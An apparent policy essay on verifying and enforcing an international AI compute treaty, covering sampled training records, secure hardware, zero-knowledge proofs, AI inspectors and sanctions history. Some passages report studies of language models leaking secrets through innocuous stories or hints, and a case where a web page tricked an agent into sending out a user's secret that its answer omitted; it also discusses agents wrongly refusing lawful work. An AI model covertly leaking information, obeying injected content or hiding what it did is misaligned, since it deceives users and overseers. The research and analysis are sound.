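| Share of false records | Computation they could hide | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The chance of catching a cheater depends mainly on how many records the inspectors check, and hardly on the total number of records. Checking 300 records takes only 0.5% of the run's computation, so inspectors could probably catch a cheater while seeing very little of the company's work.

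Inspectors have to check more if the threshold is lower. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would need only 100 false records. To have a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to check about 1,800 records, or 3% of the run. If each record covered 10 seconds instead of 100, they would still have to check about 1,800, but these would make up only 0.3% of the run. Saving a huge model every 10 seconds takes an enormous amount of storage, although a company that can reproduce its own work exactly could recreate most records when asked.

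Exact reproduction is difficult because AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so an honest re-run may not match. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide information in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes logging the details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the chips processed together, so that the re-run matches digit for digit and the check becomes pass or fail. Cankaya has demonstrated this for the output of a small model with 4 billion parameters, a much smaller task than verifying a training run on 100,000 chips.

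Re-running a record shows that the declared work took place, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. The company could claim that each stretch took 100 seconds when it took 90, and use the other 10 for a hidden run. All 300 records would pass, and the hidden run would receive about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch this, inspectors would also have to time the declared work on the same kind of chip, monitor the traffic leaving the building, or check that the chips' memory holds no second model.

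Hashes could help link the two runs that the company called separate projects. If the company had committed to each model separately, and the second run started from the model that the first one produced, the same hash would appear at the end of one log and the start of the other. A company that expected this check could change a single digit of the model between runs, which would change the hash, so the computers in the sealed room would have to compare the models themselves.

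A mismatch can come from a hardware fault rather than a violation. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can flip a digit in a computer's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but cheaters would claim to have had a fault if inspectors excused them all. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults in advance and to agree on how much more the company must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

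### Who controls the sealed room

The simplest place to check data without disclosing it is a part of a processor called secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment. It keeps the data it is working on encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. It also signs a statement of which software it is running. Both sides can read that software beforehand, and only the result leaves the secure hardware.

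Organisations that broadly trust each other can already prove compliance without handing over the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today to protect commercial secrets, but wouldn't rely on it against the United States or China.

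That caution seems right. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory and steal secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the Arden company has because it owns the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that secure hardware on AI chips still needs research before regulators or treaty bodies can rely on it. Ansari adds that the necessary features exist in data centres, but that the main AI vendors don't offer them to customers through their interfaces.

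*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the check to a data centre that both states build, guard and monitor, preferably in a neutral country. The inspected state's own data centre produces the hashes, using either secure hardware or devices on its network. It then sends encrypted records to the shared site, where the other state's tests run on them. Both states must consent before anything enters or leaves, and either might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared a raid. The tests can also stay secret, which matters because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them, and because a test for knowledge of biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge.

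If the software can't reach a verdict, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine the records and report only a yes or no. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to avoid working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In extreme cases they would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

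They expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. They think building the network devices might take only months, but leave open what it would cost to deploy them widely. Work on a neutral site could start immediately, though they know of no public solution to some of its security problems.

Some armed forces would refuse to reveal even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues sketch a speculative alternative for these cases. Both sides would inspect and seal a shipping container full of chips, and the owner would then move it to a secret place. Sensors inside would report any tampering. But a hostile inspector could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see exactly when the sensors reacted, and work out where the container was.

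Cankaya's June 2026 retrofit design keeps the records, even encrypted copies, inside the inspected data centre. Devices called taps on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and send out only the hashes. Inspectors later select a random sample to check, and the company opens those records in a checking room on the same site. The room may need only three racks of computers.

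Neither side trusts the other's chips, so the design uses optical fibre for the parts that both must trust. A fibre splitter copies the light from one fibre into two. It contains no electronics, and anyone can check it with a microscope. The company uses a splitter to get a copy of everything the inspectors' tap sends, then recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap built on the same principle, in which processors from rival parties check each other's hashes.

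In the checking room, at least three different computers receive the same records. The company trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and an outside party trusts the third. All of them must reach the same verdict before it leaves the room. The company's equipment then retransmits the verdict, which removes any message hidden in the timing or brightness of the light signal. A rigged computer could still leak a little information by disagreeing on purpose, because the inspectors would learn something from the missing verdict. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

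Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $31,000 a chip, that would be under $310 million for the Arden data centre, or ideally under $31 million. These are targets, not estimates. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, but several parts don't exist yet, including a filter for hidden messages built entirely from fixed circuits. The taps are better suited to monitoring a chatbot than a training run. To monitor training, inspectors would have to seal off the whole cluster or tap much faster internal cables. Cankaya published the design as a draft so that experts could find its flaws.

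The choice between the two plans depends partly on which building is easier to guard. A neutral site puts everyone's secrets in one place, while the retrofit needs a heavily guarded room in every data centre. A government seems more likely to accept the retrofit because its secrets never leave its territory, but the inspectors then depend on equipment in the suspect's building.

### Replacing the room with a proof

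A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the sealed room unnecessary. The company proves that it knows secret data w for which a public calculation C, given a public input x, produces a stated result y, so that C(x, w) = y. The proof reveals nothing else about w. For a training record, w would be the model and data, C the training procedure, and x and y the hashes from before and after training. The company produces the proof on its own machines, and anyone can check it.

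The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof takes. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. The chip could process those tokens in well under a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. If the same ratio held for training, proving 300 of the Arden records would take about ten times as much computation as the whole run. The overhead seems to grow more slowly than the model, so proofs for a large model might take closer to one run's worth of computation than ten. That is still far too much, so the company would have to cut its log into much smaller records.

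Random sampling makes proofs much more practical for checking a chatbot, because each record is only one request. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips, used only to produce proofs, can prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeds, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule, after checking only one in 1.6 million. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 proving chips.

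"Zero-knowledge" proofs also hide less than their name suggests. The usual methods hide a model's contents but reveal its general design. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which presents a system for proving what a commercial AI service did, lists what an observer can still see, including how long the model's hidden reasoning was and when each part of the answer arrived. Customers already see these details for their own requests, but a treaty body that collected them for millions of requests could learn how busy a company was and perhaps what kind of work it was doing. Daley wants the technical body to measure this kind of leak.

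### Screening DNA orders in secret

Biology has a working system of this kind. Firms make DNA to order for researchers, and a few customers might want parts of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers free software that checks orders against a list of hazards while keeping both the customer's sequence and the list hidden. The sequence may be a trade secret, and the list would tell a terrorist what to order.

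The DNA maker's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, most of them 30 letters long, and turns each one into a number x. It picks a secret random number r and sends xʳ to several key servers. Each server holds only a share of a key k, so none can use the key alone. Together they return xʳᵏ, and the maker's computer removes r to get xᵏ. It then checks whether xᵏ appears in a database where every hazard has been scrambled with the same key. This lets the maker screen the order without revealing it to the servers or seeing the list of hazards.

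Baum and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by firms in the United States, Europe and China. Sherman and colleagues (2025) reviewed its security and didn't break the cryptography, but they found that the servers couldn't reliably verify who was contacting them. An attacker who controlled one of the servers could therefore get around the query limit and discover what was on the list by making many guesses. The developers fixed this in a later version.

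This is about as unintrusive as screening can be for an honest researcher, since no human looks at the order unless it matches the list. If it does, the DNA maker knows who the customer is and can ask what the DNA is for. Laboratories with permission to work on a listed organism can attach a digital certificate instead. But the customer has to trust whoever compiled the list, and a firm that doesn't use the software can still fill a dangerous order.

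### AI inspectors that forget

The methods above suit rules that a program can check exactly. A rule such as "don't use the model to plan cyberattacks" requires interpretation, which makes AI inspectors attractive. Rowstron's prototype inspector can give only four fixed answers and keeps nothing after each session. It encrypts its reasoning so that only the data's owner can read it, for example to use as a defense in court. The prototype can run a small model entirely inside the secure hardware. It can also use a stronger model outside that hardware, but then the owner has to trust the AI company that runs the model.

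The limit of 80 bits a session protects a model or a code base much better than it protects a person, because singling out one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits. A hostile government could use its forty questions to find out which engineer had worked on a particular project, and asking again in a new session would reveal more.

Inspectors can check that a computer no longer holds its old data. Cankaya describes filling the computer's entire memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. If the computer returns them all quickly enough, it has no room left for the old data. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

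An AI inspector could also leak what it has read by writing a report before it forgets. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked each for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that word as the secret. For five of the seven, it was right 64–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The word never appeared, but a model with the secret word "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to avoid every association, most models wrote so far from the word that the second model usually chose the wrong story, which reveals the secret just as well.

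Other tests support this. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but statistical decoders detected traces of it in their other output. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) asked people and models to give hints about a secret word that would be meaningful to an ally who knew the word but not to an outsider. On a scale from 0 (guesswork) to 100 (certainty), the outsider scored 34 with people's hints and 69 with those of Claude Opus 4.6, although both sets were about equally useful to the ally. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but Holtzman and West found that larger models leaked more than small ones in the two families they compared.

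Short jokes leaked nothing in Holtzman and West's tests, mostly because the models kept telling the same few jokes. This supports Rowstron's choice of four fixed answers, which can reveal very little secret information. But a government that receives only the answer "false" can't explain to other governments what its rival did wrong, and they may hesitate to impose sanctions based on that answer alone.

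Zero-knowledge methods also have a mathematical limit when rules require judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for all checks that depend on an outside source, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment, even if the verifier has plenty of time. The limit also applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge.

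Suppose a company says that its secret molecule passes every safety test. An outsider can't be sure without eventually asking the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Otherwise, a company with no such molecule could make up the results and send exactly the same messages. The same problem could arise with a ban on models that can help someone make a pathogen, if an expert has to judge the model's answers. A cap on FLOP avoids this problem because a computer can do the whole check.

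Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the limit. If the laboratory or expert signs each answer digitally, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds the right signed answers. The signer still sees the secret, so this method limits exposure to a few people but does not eliminate it. Some checks may also be possible without a signature, since the impossibility proof rules out only a method that works for every case.

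### Hiding the data doesn't limit the search

All these methods protect information outside the scope of a search, but none of them limits that scope. The dispute over scanning private messages and photos has largely been about this lack of a limit.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its online storage against a list of known child abuse images. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, and Apple would learn nothing about the photos until about 30 of them matched. The cryptography was good, but Abelson and colleagues (2021) objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that the system could search for anything a government wanted if someone changed the list, and that users couldn't tell, because the list contained only fingerprints. Kulshrestha and Mayer, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, publicly warned against using it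 for the same reason. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. That year the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to look for new images as well as known ones, and for adults grooming children, which requires software to interpret conversations.

The objection is stronger for a treaty. Cankaya's checking room can run any program that both the inspected and inspecting sides have signed. This protects each government from the other, but it doesn't protect the customers whose conversations are in the records, because they don't sign anything. If both governments wanted to know who was asking a chatbot about protests, they could use the system to find out without breaching its safeguards. Cankaya also wants companies to keep old records so that better software can re-examine them later. This deters cheats, who can't know what future software will detect, but it would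 also allow new searches of years of past conversations.

One reply is to make the rules public. Apple had promised to use only images that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied, and to publish a hash of the list so that users could confirm that everyone had the same one. The hash would not have shown what was on the list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed proofs that can show that named organisations approved the whole list, or that a particular lawful image is not on it. Their proofs also ensure that users eventually learn about false matches. A treaty body could similarly publish its screening program and let anyone check that its hash matches that of the program running in the sealed room, but this helps only if the public has some say over who may change the search rules.

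Public rules conflict with secret tests, though. SecureDNA can't publish its list of hazards. Harack and colleagues want to keep test questions from developers, and they suggest that each side examine the other's hidden tests with its own software or, if necessary, a human assessor. That could reassure the two governments, but everyone else would have to trust them.

Another reply is to keep a record whenever data get out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system for AI services that run in secure hardware. Before a user's data can leave the hardware, CORDE must log exactly what it is sending, to whom and why. The user can read this log, and the company can't secretly alter it. In one demonstration, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The agent's answer didn't mention the leak, but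 the log recorded it. Keeping the log slowed tasks by only about 0.5%.

CORDE doesn't prevent an abusive search or control what the recipient does with the data. It also depends on the secure hardware working and on the company fearing exposure. A business with customers to lose may fear it, but a government is less likely to. An inspectorate might not want such a log, because investigators who thought the Arden company was hiding a run would not want it to read what they had searched for. Banks' reports on their customers are kept secret for a similar reason.

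The most dependable protection may be equipment that can't do the wider search. A device with fixed circuits that only counts operations can't look for dissidents, whoever controls it. If a treaty only capped training, its inspectors wouldn't need to read any conversations. Cankaya doubts that operation counts would be enough to catch covert development, and prefers evidence detailed enough to test for almost any rule. That detail makes the system better at adapting to new ways of cheating, but also easier to turn against the people who use AI.

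## Deciding which violations to punish

Suppose the computers in the sealed room all show that the Arden company broke the cap, and every government accepts the result. The company still faces no penalty until somebody decides to punish it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?", when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

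Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), an earlier study for the research institute RAND, considers four consequences a cheater might face: world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. Restoring the old situation isn't enough either, because it takes away the cheater's gain but adds no penalty. F is then zero, and cheating is worth (1 − p)g. With a gain of 100 and a 95% chance of detection, cheating is still worth 5 on average. Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) quotes Iklé's version of the cheater's reasoning: "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to go beyond restoration, which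 means spending more on its own defence and risking a faster arms race.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Its forces kept using chlorine and sarin. In 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russian and American support, created a team to identify who was responsible. The team worked with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and blamed the Syrian government for several attacks.

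UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017) reports that nine of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted in February 2017 for sanctions over the use of chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia and China vetoed them. The sanctions would have covered 11 Syrians, mostly military commanders, and 10 organisations. DW's *Russia vetoes UN sanctions on Syria* (2017) reports that Russia said there was not enough proof. President Putin also warned that sanctions would undermine peace talks then under way in Geneva (Business Recorder's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*). Punishing a government often does endanger something else that other governments want from it. But Russia was also Syria's main military ally, so it had reason to use either argument whether or not it was true.

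That autumn the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Russia rejected the finding and cast its tenth veto on Syria to block an extension of their mandate (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). The next day it vetoed a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, and the investigation ended (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). More accurate detection would not have changed this outcome, since the investigators had already named the culprit when Russia blocked the extensions.

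Other penalties didn't need the Council's approval. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and struck again a year later with Britain and France. In the OPCW, where no country has a veto, members voted in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September 2026, the first such work since 2014. This fits a pattern Roberts noticed in 2001, that serious violators have rarely returned to compliance without a change of regime.

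Governments may also doubt the accuser. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this damaged the credibility of later American accusations, and adds that other countries may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join penalties. A breach worries some countries more than others. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

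Secrecy makes it harder to settle doubts about an accusation. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the White House published a summary of its evidence and said it had to withhold the rest to protect its sources. An accuser may reasonably value an informant more than one successful accusation. A partial solution is to use secret intelligence only to tell inspectors where to look, and to base the accusation on what they find there. Other governments can check those findings, as they can commercial satellite images and air samples.

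### Help or penalties

Some breaches may not call for punishment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the rule is unclear, the government lacks the money or staff to follow it, or the required change takes longer than expected. In these cases, clearer rules, technical help and negotiation work better than sanctions. They cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

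Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove states generally comply. Anyone trying to count would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat general compliance as a useful starting assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a good compliance record may only show that states sign treaties they can easily keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

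In their example, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. If one cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the treaty for a time. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. A cut of about 37% requires a permanent suspension, and no threat of suspension can sustain a deeper cut. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

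The record partly supports this argument. The SALT II treaty let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%, so complying with it required little sacrifice. But the INF Treaty and START required much deeper cuts and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that those treaties demanded less than they appear to, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. That explanation is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two countries signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

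Both sides of the debate cite the rules on oil tankers. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could measure the discharges reliably, and they ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that the officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy checks and the power to detain, since owners would have had little reason to comply if a ship that failed inspection could sail anyway.

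Easy detection helps Chayes and Chayes' approach by finding honest mistakes early, such as the leaks that methane operators fixed once they learned of them. Detailed records may also show whether someone miscounted a training run or deliberately split it in two. But easy detection also exposes small breaches that governments used to ignore. Chayes and Chayes compare acceptable compliance to speed enforcement on American highways, where police tolerate average speeds about ten miles an hour above the limit. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without seriously trying to leave the treaties. If software produced thousands of such allegations a year, governments might find it harder to defend ignoring them to their own citizens.

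By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, more reliable detection makes deeper treaties possible with the same penalty. Suppose governments will never impose a penalty above 50, and a cheater who is punished also loses the gain. The earlier deterrence condition then implies that a 50% chance of detection deters breaches worth up to 50, and a 95% chance deters breaches worth up to 950. But if governments punish only three in ten of the breaches they detect, the limit falls from 950 to about 20. A treaty that stops companies from building very valuable AI models would be unusually deep, so the case for penalties is stronger there than in most of the examples Chayes and Chayes discuss.

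### Penalties that need no vote

Governments can make a response more likely by agreeing in advance on a penalty that a finding of violation triggers automatically. The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes close to this. Under the previous trade rules, an accused government could veto both the ruling against it and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. Under the WTO's rules, the ruling and the retaliation go ahead unless every member objects, including the one that won the case.

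Under the Security Council resolution behind the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

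Governments can still obstruct automatic penalties. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions on Iran. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few judges to hear new cases. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing. Trade procedures are also slow. The original timetable allowed eighteen months for a ruling, nearly five times as long as a forbidden run would take in Arden.

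Automatic penalties avoid delay, but they also prevent governments from deciding whether a violation is worth punishing. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. A treaty limiting missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country, facing outward. The United States complained for years and tied the issue to future agreements, but it kept the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. If the treaty had ended automatically, the United States would have lost limits it still wanted because of a radar that did not threaten its security.

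Political leaders may also want room to break the rules themselves. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders keep trade penalties low because a powerful domestic industry may one day demand protection. Negotiators may therefore find it hard to get severe automatic penalties into a treaty.

A sensible compromise is to make small, reversible measures automatic and decide on severe ones case by case. An automatic measure needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. In the earlier example with a million activities, the first check flagged about ten violations and a thousand innocent activities. Pausing all of them makes sense only if a violation does at least 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. After the second check, when about half of the flags are correct, a violation need only do about as much harm as an unnecessary pause.

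If inspectors find a suspicious run in Arden on day 40, the run has 76 days left. An automatic two-week pause would leave time for a first hearing without letting the company finish. But if each chip's time is worth $2 an hour, pausing all 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The treaty should limit the pause to the suspicious job where possible, and pay the company if the alarm was false.

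### What an accused party needs

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases based on Horizon, a faulty accounting system that reported nonexistent shortfalls. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the accused could not get the records that would have shown the faults. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

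Horizon was ordinary accounting software. An AI system that judges whether two training runs belong together would be harder to challenge, because even its developers may be unable to explain its answer. An accused firm would need at least the following:

| What it needs | In the Arden case |
|---|---|
| A specific charge | The rule, the dates and the records behind the alert, rather than a risk score |
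| Access to the evidence | The software version, the data it received, and its error rate on similar innocent cases |
| A chance to test the software | An expert chosen by the company repeats the check and changes details that shouldn't affect the result |
| A chance to explain | The company can show that a chip failed or that the rule was unclear |
| An independent decision | People who did not make the accusation decide, and give written reasons |
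| A remedy for mistakes | Compensation, a public correction, and deletion of the data collected |

Repeating the check matters because AI verdicts can be unstable, as they were in Rowstron's test. The people deciding the case also need to know how rare violations are, so they don't mistake a low error rate for strong evidence of guilt.

The right to explain covers the excuses that Chayes and Chayes compare to defences in court, as well as facts that outsiders can't see. When the Reagan administration tested missile defences in space, a Pentagon legal unit checked each test against the treaty. It often approved a test because the equipment had too little power to count as a banned component. Soviet observers couldn't see how little power the equipment had, and the unit's rules were secret. A company in the same position would need a way to prove such a fact privately, perhaps in the sealed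 room.

These rights conflict with secrecy, because showing a cheater how the software works may help it avoid detection next time. An independent expert could examine the software under a confidentiality agreement, but the accused would then have to trust an expert who couldn't tell it everything. Some secrecy is probably acceptable while investigators decide where to look, but a severe penalty should not rest on evidence that the accused can't challenge.

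Governments and large firms can afford lawyers, but an engineer whose name appears in the logs may not even be a party to the case. The engineer's government might also find it convenient to blame the engineer alone for a run it had secretly approved. Anyone who could lose a job or go to prison should therefore have separate notice, legal help and a hearing.

### The case for missing some violations

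Even with fair procedures, catching every breach might be a mistake. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, an opinion piece by the head of the company FairPlay, argues that legislators write broad laws because they expect officials to miss or ignore most minor violations. If the chance of punishment rises from 1% to 99%, the law becomes far harsher without anyone voting to change it. Human officials can also give a warning or ignore a trivial offence, which reduces the harm from badly written rules.

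Treaties depend on leniency too. Chayes and Chayes observe that governments often agree to a strict rule and then weaken it when they carry it out. If governments knew that software would catch every breach, some would insist on weaker rules or refuse to sign. Better detection could therefore lead to treaties that governments comply with more but that require less of them, the outcome Downs and colleagues warn about.

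A more serious worry is that perfect enforcement would prevent reform. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Jon Penney, who studied Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden revelations, give two examples in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026). In many places, same-sex relationships and marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Attitudes changed partly because some people broke the law and others saw how they lived. If AI surveillance had frightened the lawbreakers into obeying, the public might never have changed its mind.

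A 1961 treaty restricts cannabis to medical and scientific uses, but Uruguay legalised recreational use in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018. The board that monitors the treaty objected, but neither country suffered a serious penalty, and other governments could see this. In 2020 a UN commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the treaty's strictest category, although the treaty still forbids recreational use.

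The argument for tolerating some violations is much weaker for a few catastrophic acts. Society has little to learn from letting someone use a nerve agent, and nobody can reverse the deaths it may cause. Tolerating a breach is useful when its effects are limited and people can stop if they dislike the result.

How well that reply applies to AI depends on the rule. It is strong for a rule against models that could help someone start a pandemic. But MIRI's draft would ban training runs far smaller than those behind many existing models, along with some research and teaching. Many of the people it restricts would be doing nothing dangerous, and some might be right that the limit is too low. Stricter monitoring would stop them from challenging the rule by breaking it, so a rule this broad needs legal ways to challenge it, such as exemptions, published reasons and an expiry date.

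Another reply is that more certain detection allows milder penalties, as the deterrence condition implies. If legislators did reduce them, someone who breaks a bad rule on principle could do so openly and bear the penalty. But they could still lose a job or be refused a visa because of a permanent record of the offence.

Officials could also detect every violation and punish only the ones that matter. This keeps their discretion, but it gives them a file on everyone and lets them choose whom to pursue, which makes it easier for them to abuse their power.

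### AI agents that refuse

Another approach is to prevent violations. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that obey their users unless an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. The proposal covers agents that governments use, for work such as logistics, intelligence and military planning, and leaves agents used by private companies for later.

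Suppose Arden's government asks such an agent to schedule work in a state data centre. Before acting, the agent would check the request and its own plan against the treaty. If the request was for a single run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the cap, the agent would refuse, so inspectors would not have to find the run afterwards and an ally could not veto a penalty for it. The proposal's supporters hope this would let states trust each other's agents without closely monitoring everything the agents do.

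A court punishing a violation can examine what happened, hear an explanation and reduce the penalty, but an agent deciding whether to refuse an act beforehand has only the information available at the time. If the government requests two runs like the Arden company's, the agent must judge whether they count as one. A wrong refusal could block lawful work, perhaps in an emergency, and a wrong approval could allow the violation. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or creating special rules and a tribunal for disputed cases. A tribunal would help with recurring questions, but the agent would still have to decide urgent ones. If officials could overrule the agent's refusals, a government that wanted to cheat could overrule them too.

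Prevention also leaves less room for principled lawbreaking. A person who expects a fine can decide that breaking the rule is worth it, but if an agent refuses to help, the person loses that choice for any task that needs the agent. For now the loss would be limited, because people could still do many things themselves or with other software.

That freedom is also the proposal's main weakness as a way to enforce a treaty. A government could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and secretly use others. Inspectors could compare the hash of a declared agent with that of the approved version, which would reveal much less than reading the agent's work. They would still have to look for undeclared agents, which would again depend on chips, data centres and informants.

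Separate ballast tanks on oil tankers were a similar safeguard, since they prevented pollution instead of punishing it. Owners still had to expect that ports would detain ships that lacked the tanks. Governments that relied on treaty-following agents would likewise need a penalty for states that used other agents, and would have to agree to impose it.

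## Who controls the monitoring system

Most of the safeguards described so far protect governments and companies from each other. They do much less to protect people whose own government runs the monitoring, or countries that have no say in it. How much risk of abuse is worth accepting depends on what the monitoring prevents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that preventing some catastrophes could require watching everybody.

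### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a hypothetical world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery.

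1. Some people would do it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever it cost them. In a world of 8.3 billion, that is over 8,000 people.
2. Threats would not stop them. In the deterrence condition, no penalty F is large enough for someone who doesn't mind being punished.
3. Other measures help only in some cases. Scientists would rediscover a secret recipe, and governments can't remove all glass and metal. Because a few attackers are enough, halving their number might cut the risk by only 5–10%.
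4. States would therefore have to catch people while they were still preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.
5. A state that refused to do this would endanger everyone else, so some form of global governance would have to make it comply.

The police would have to be almost perfect. If 8,300 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, the world would lose 83 cities. At 99.9%, it would still lose eight.

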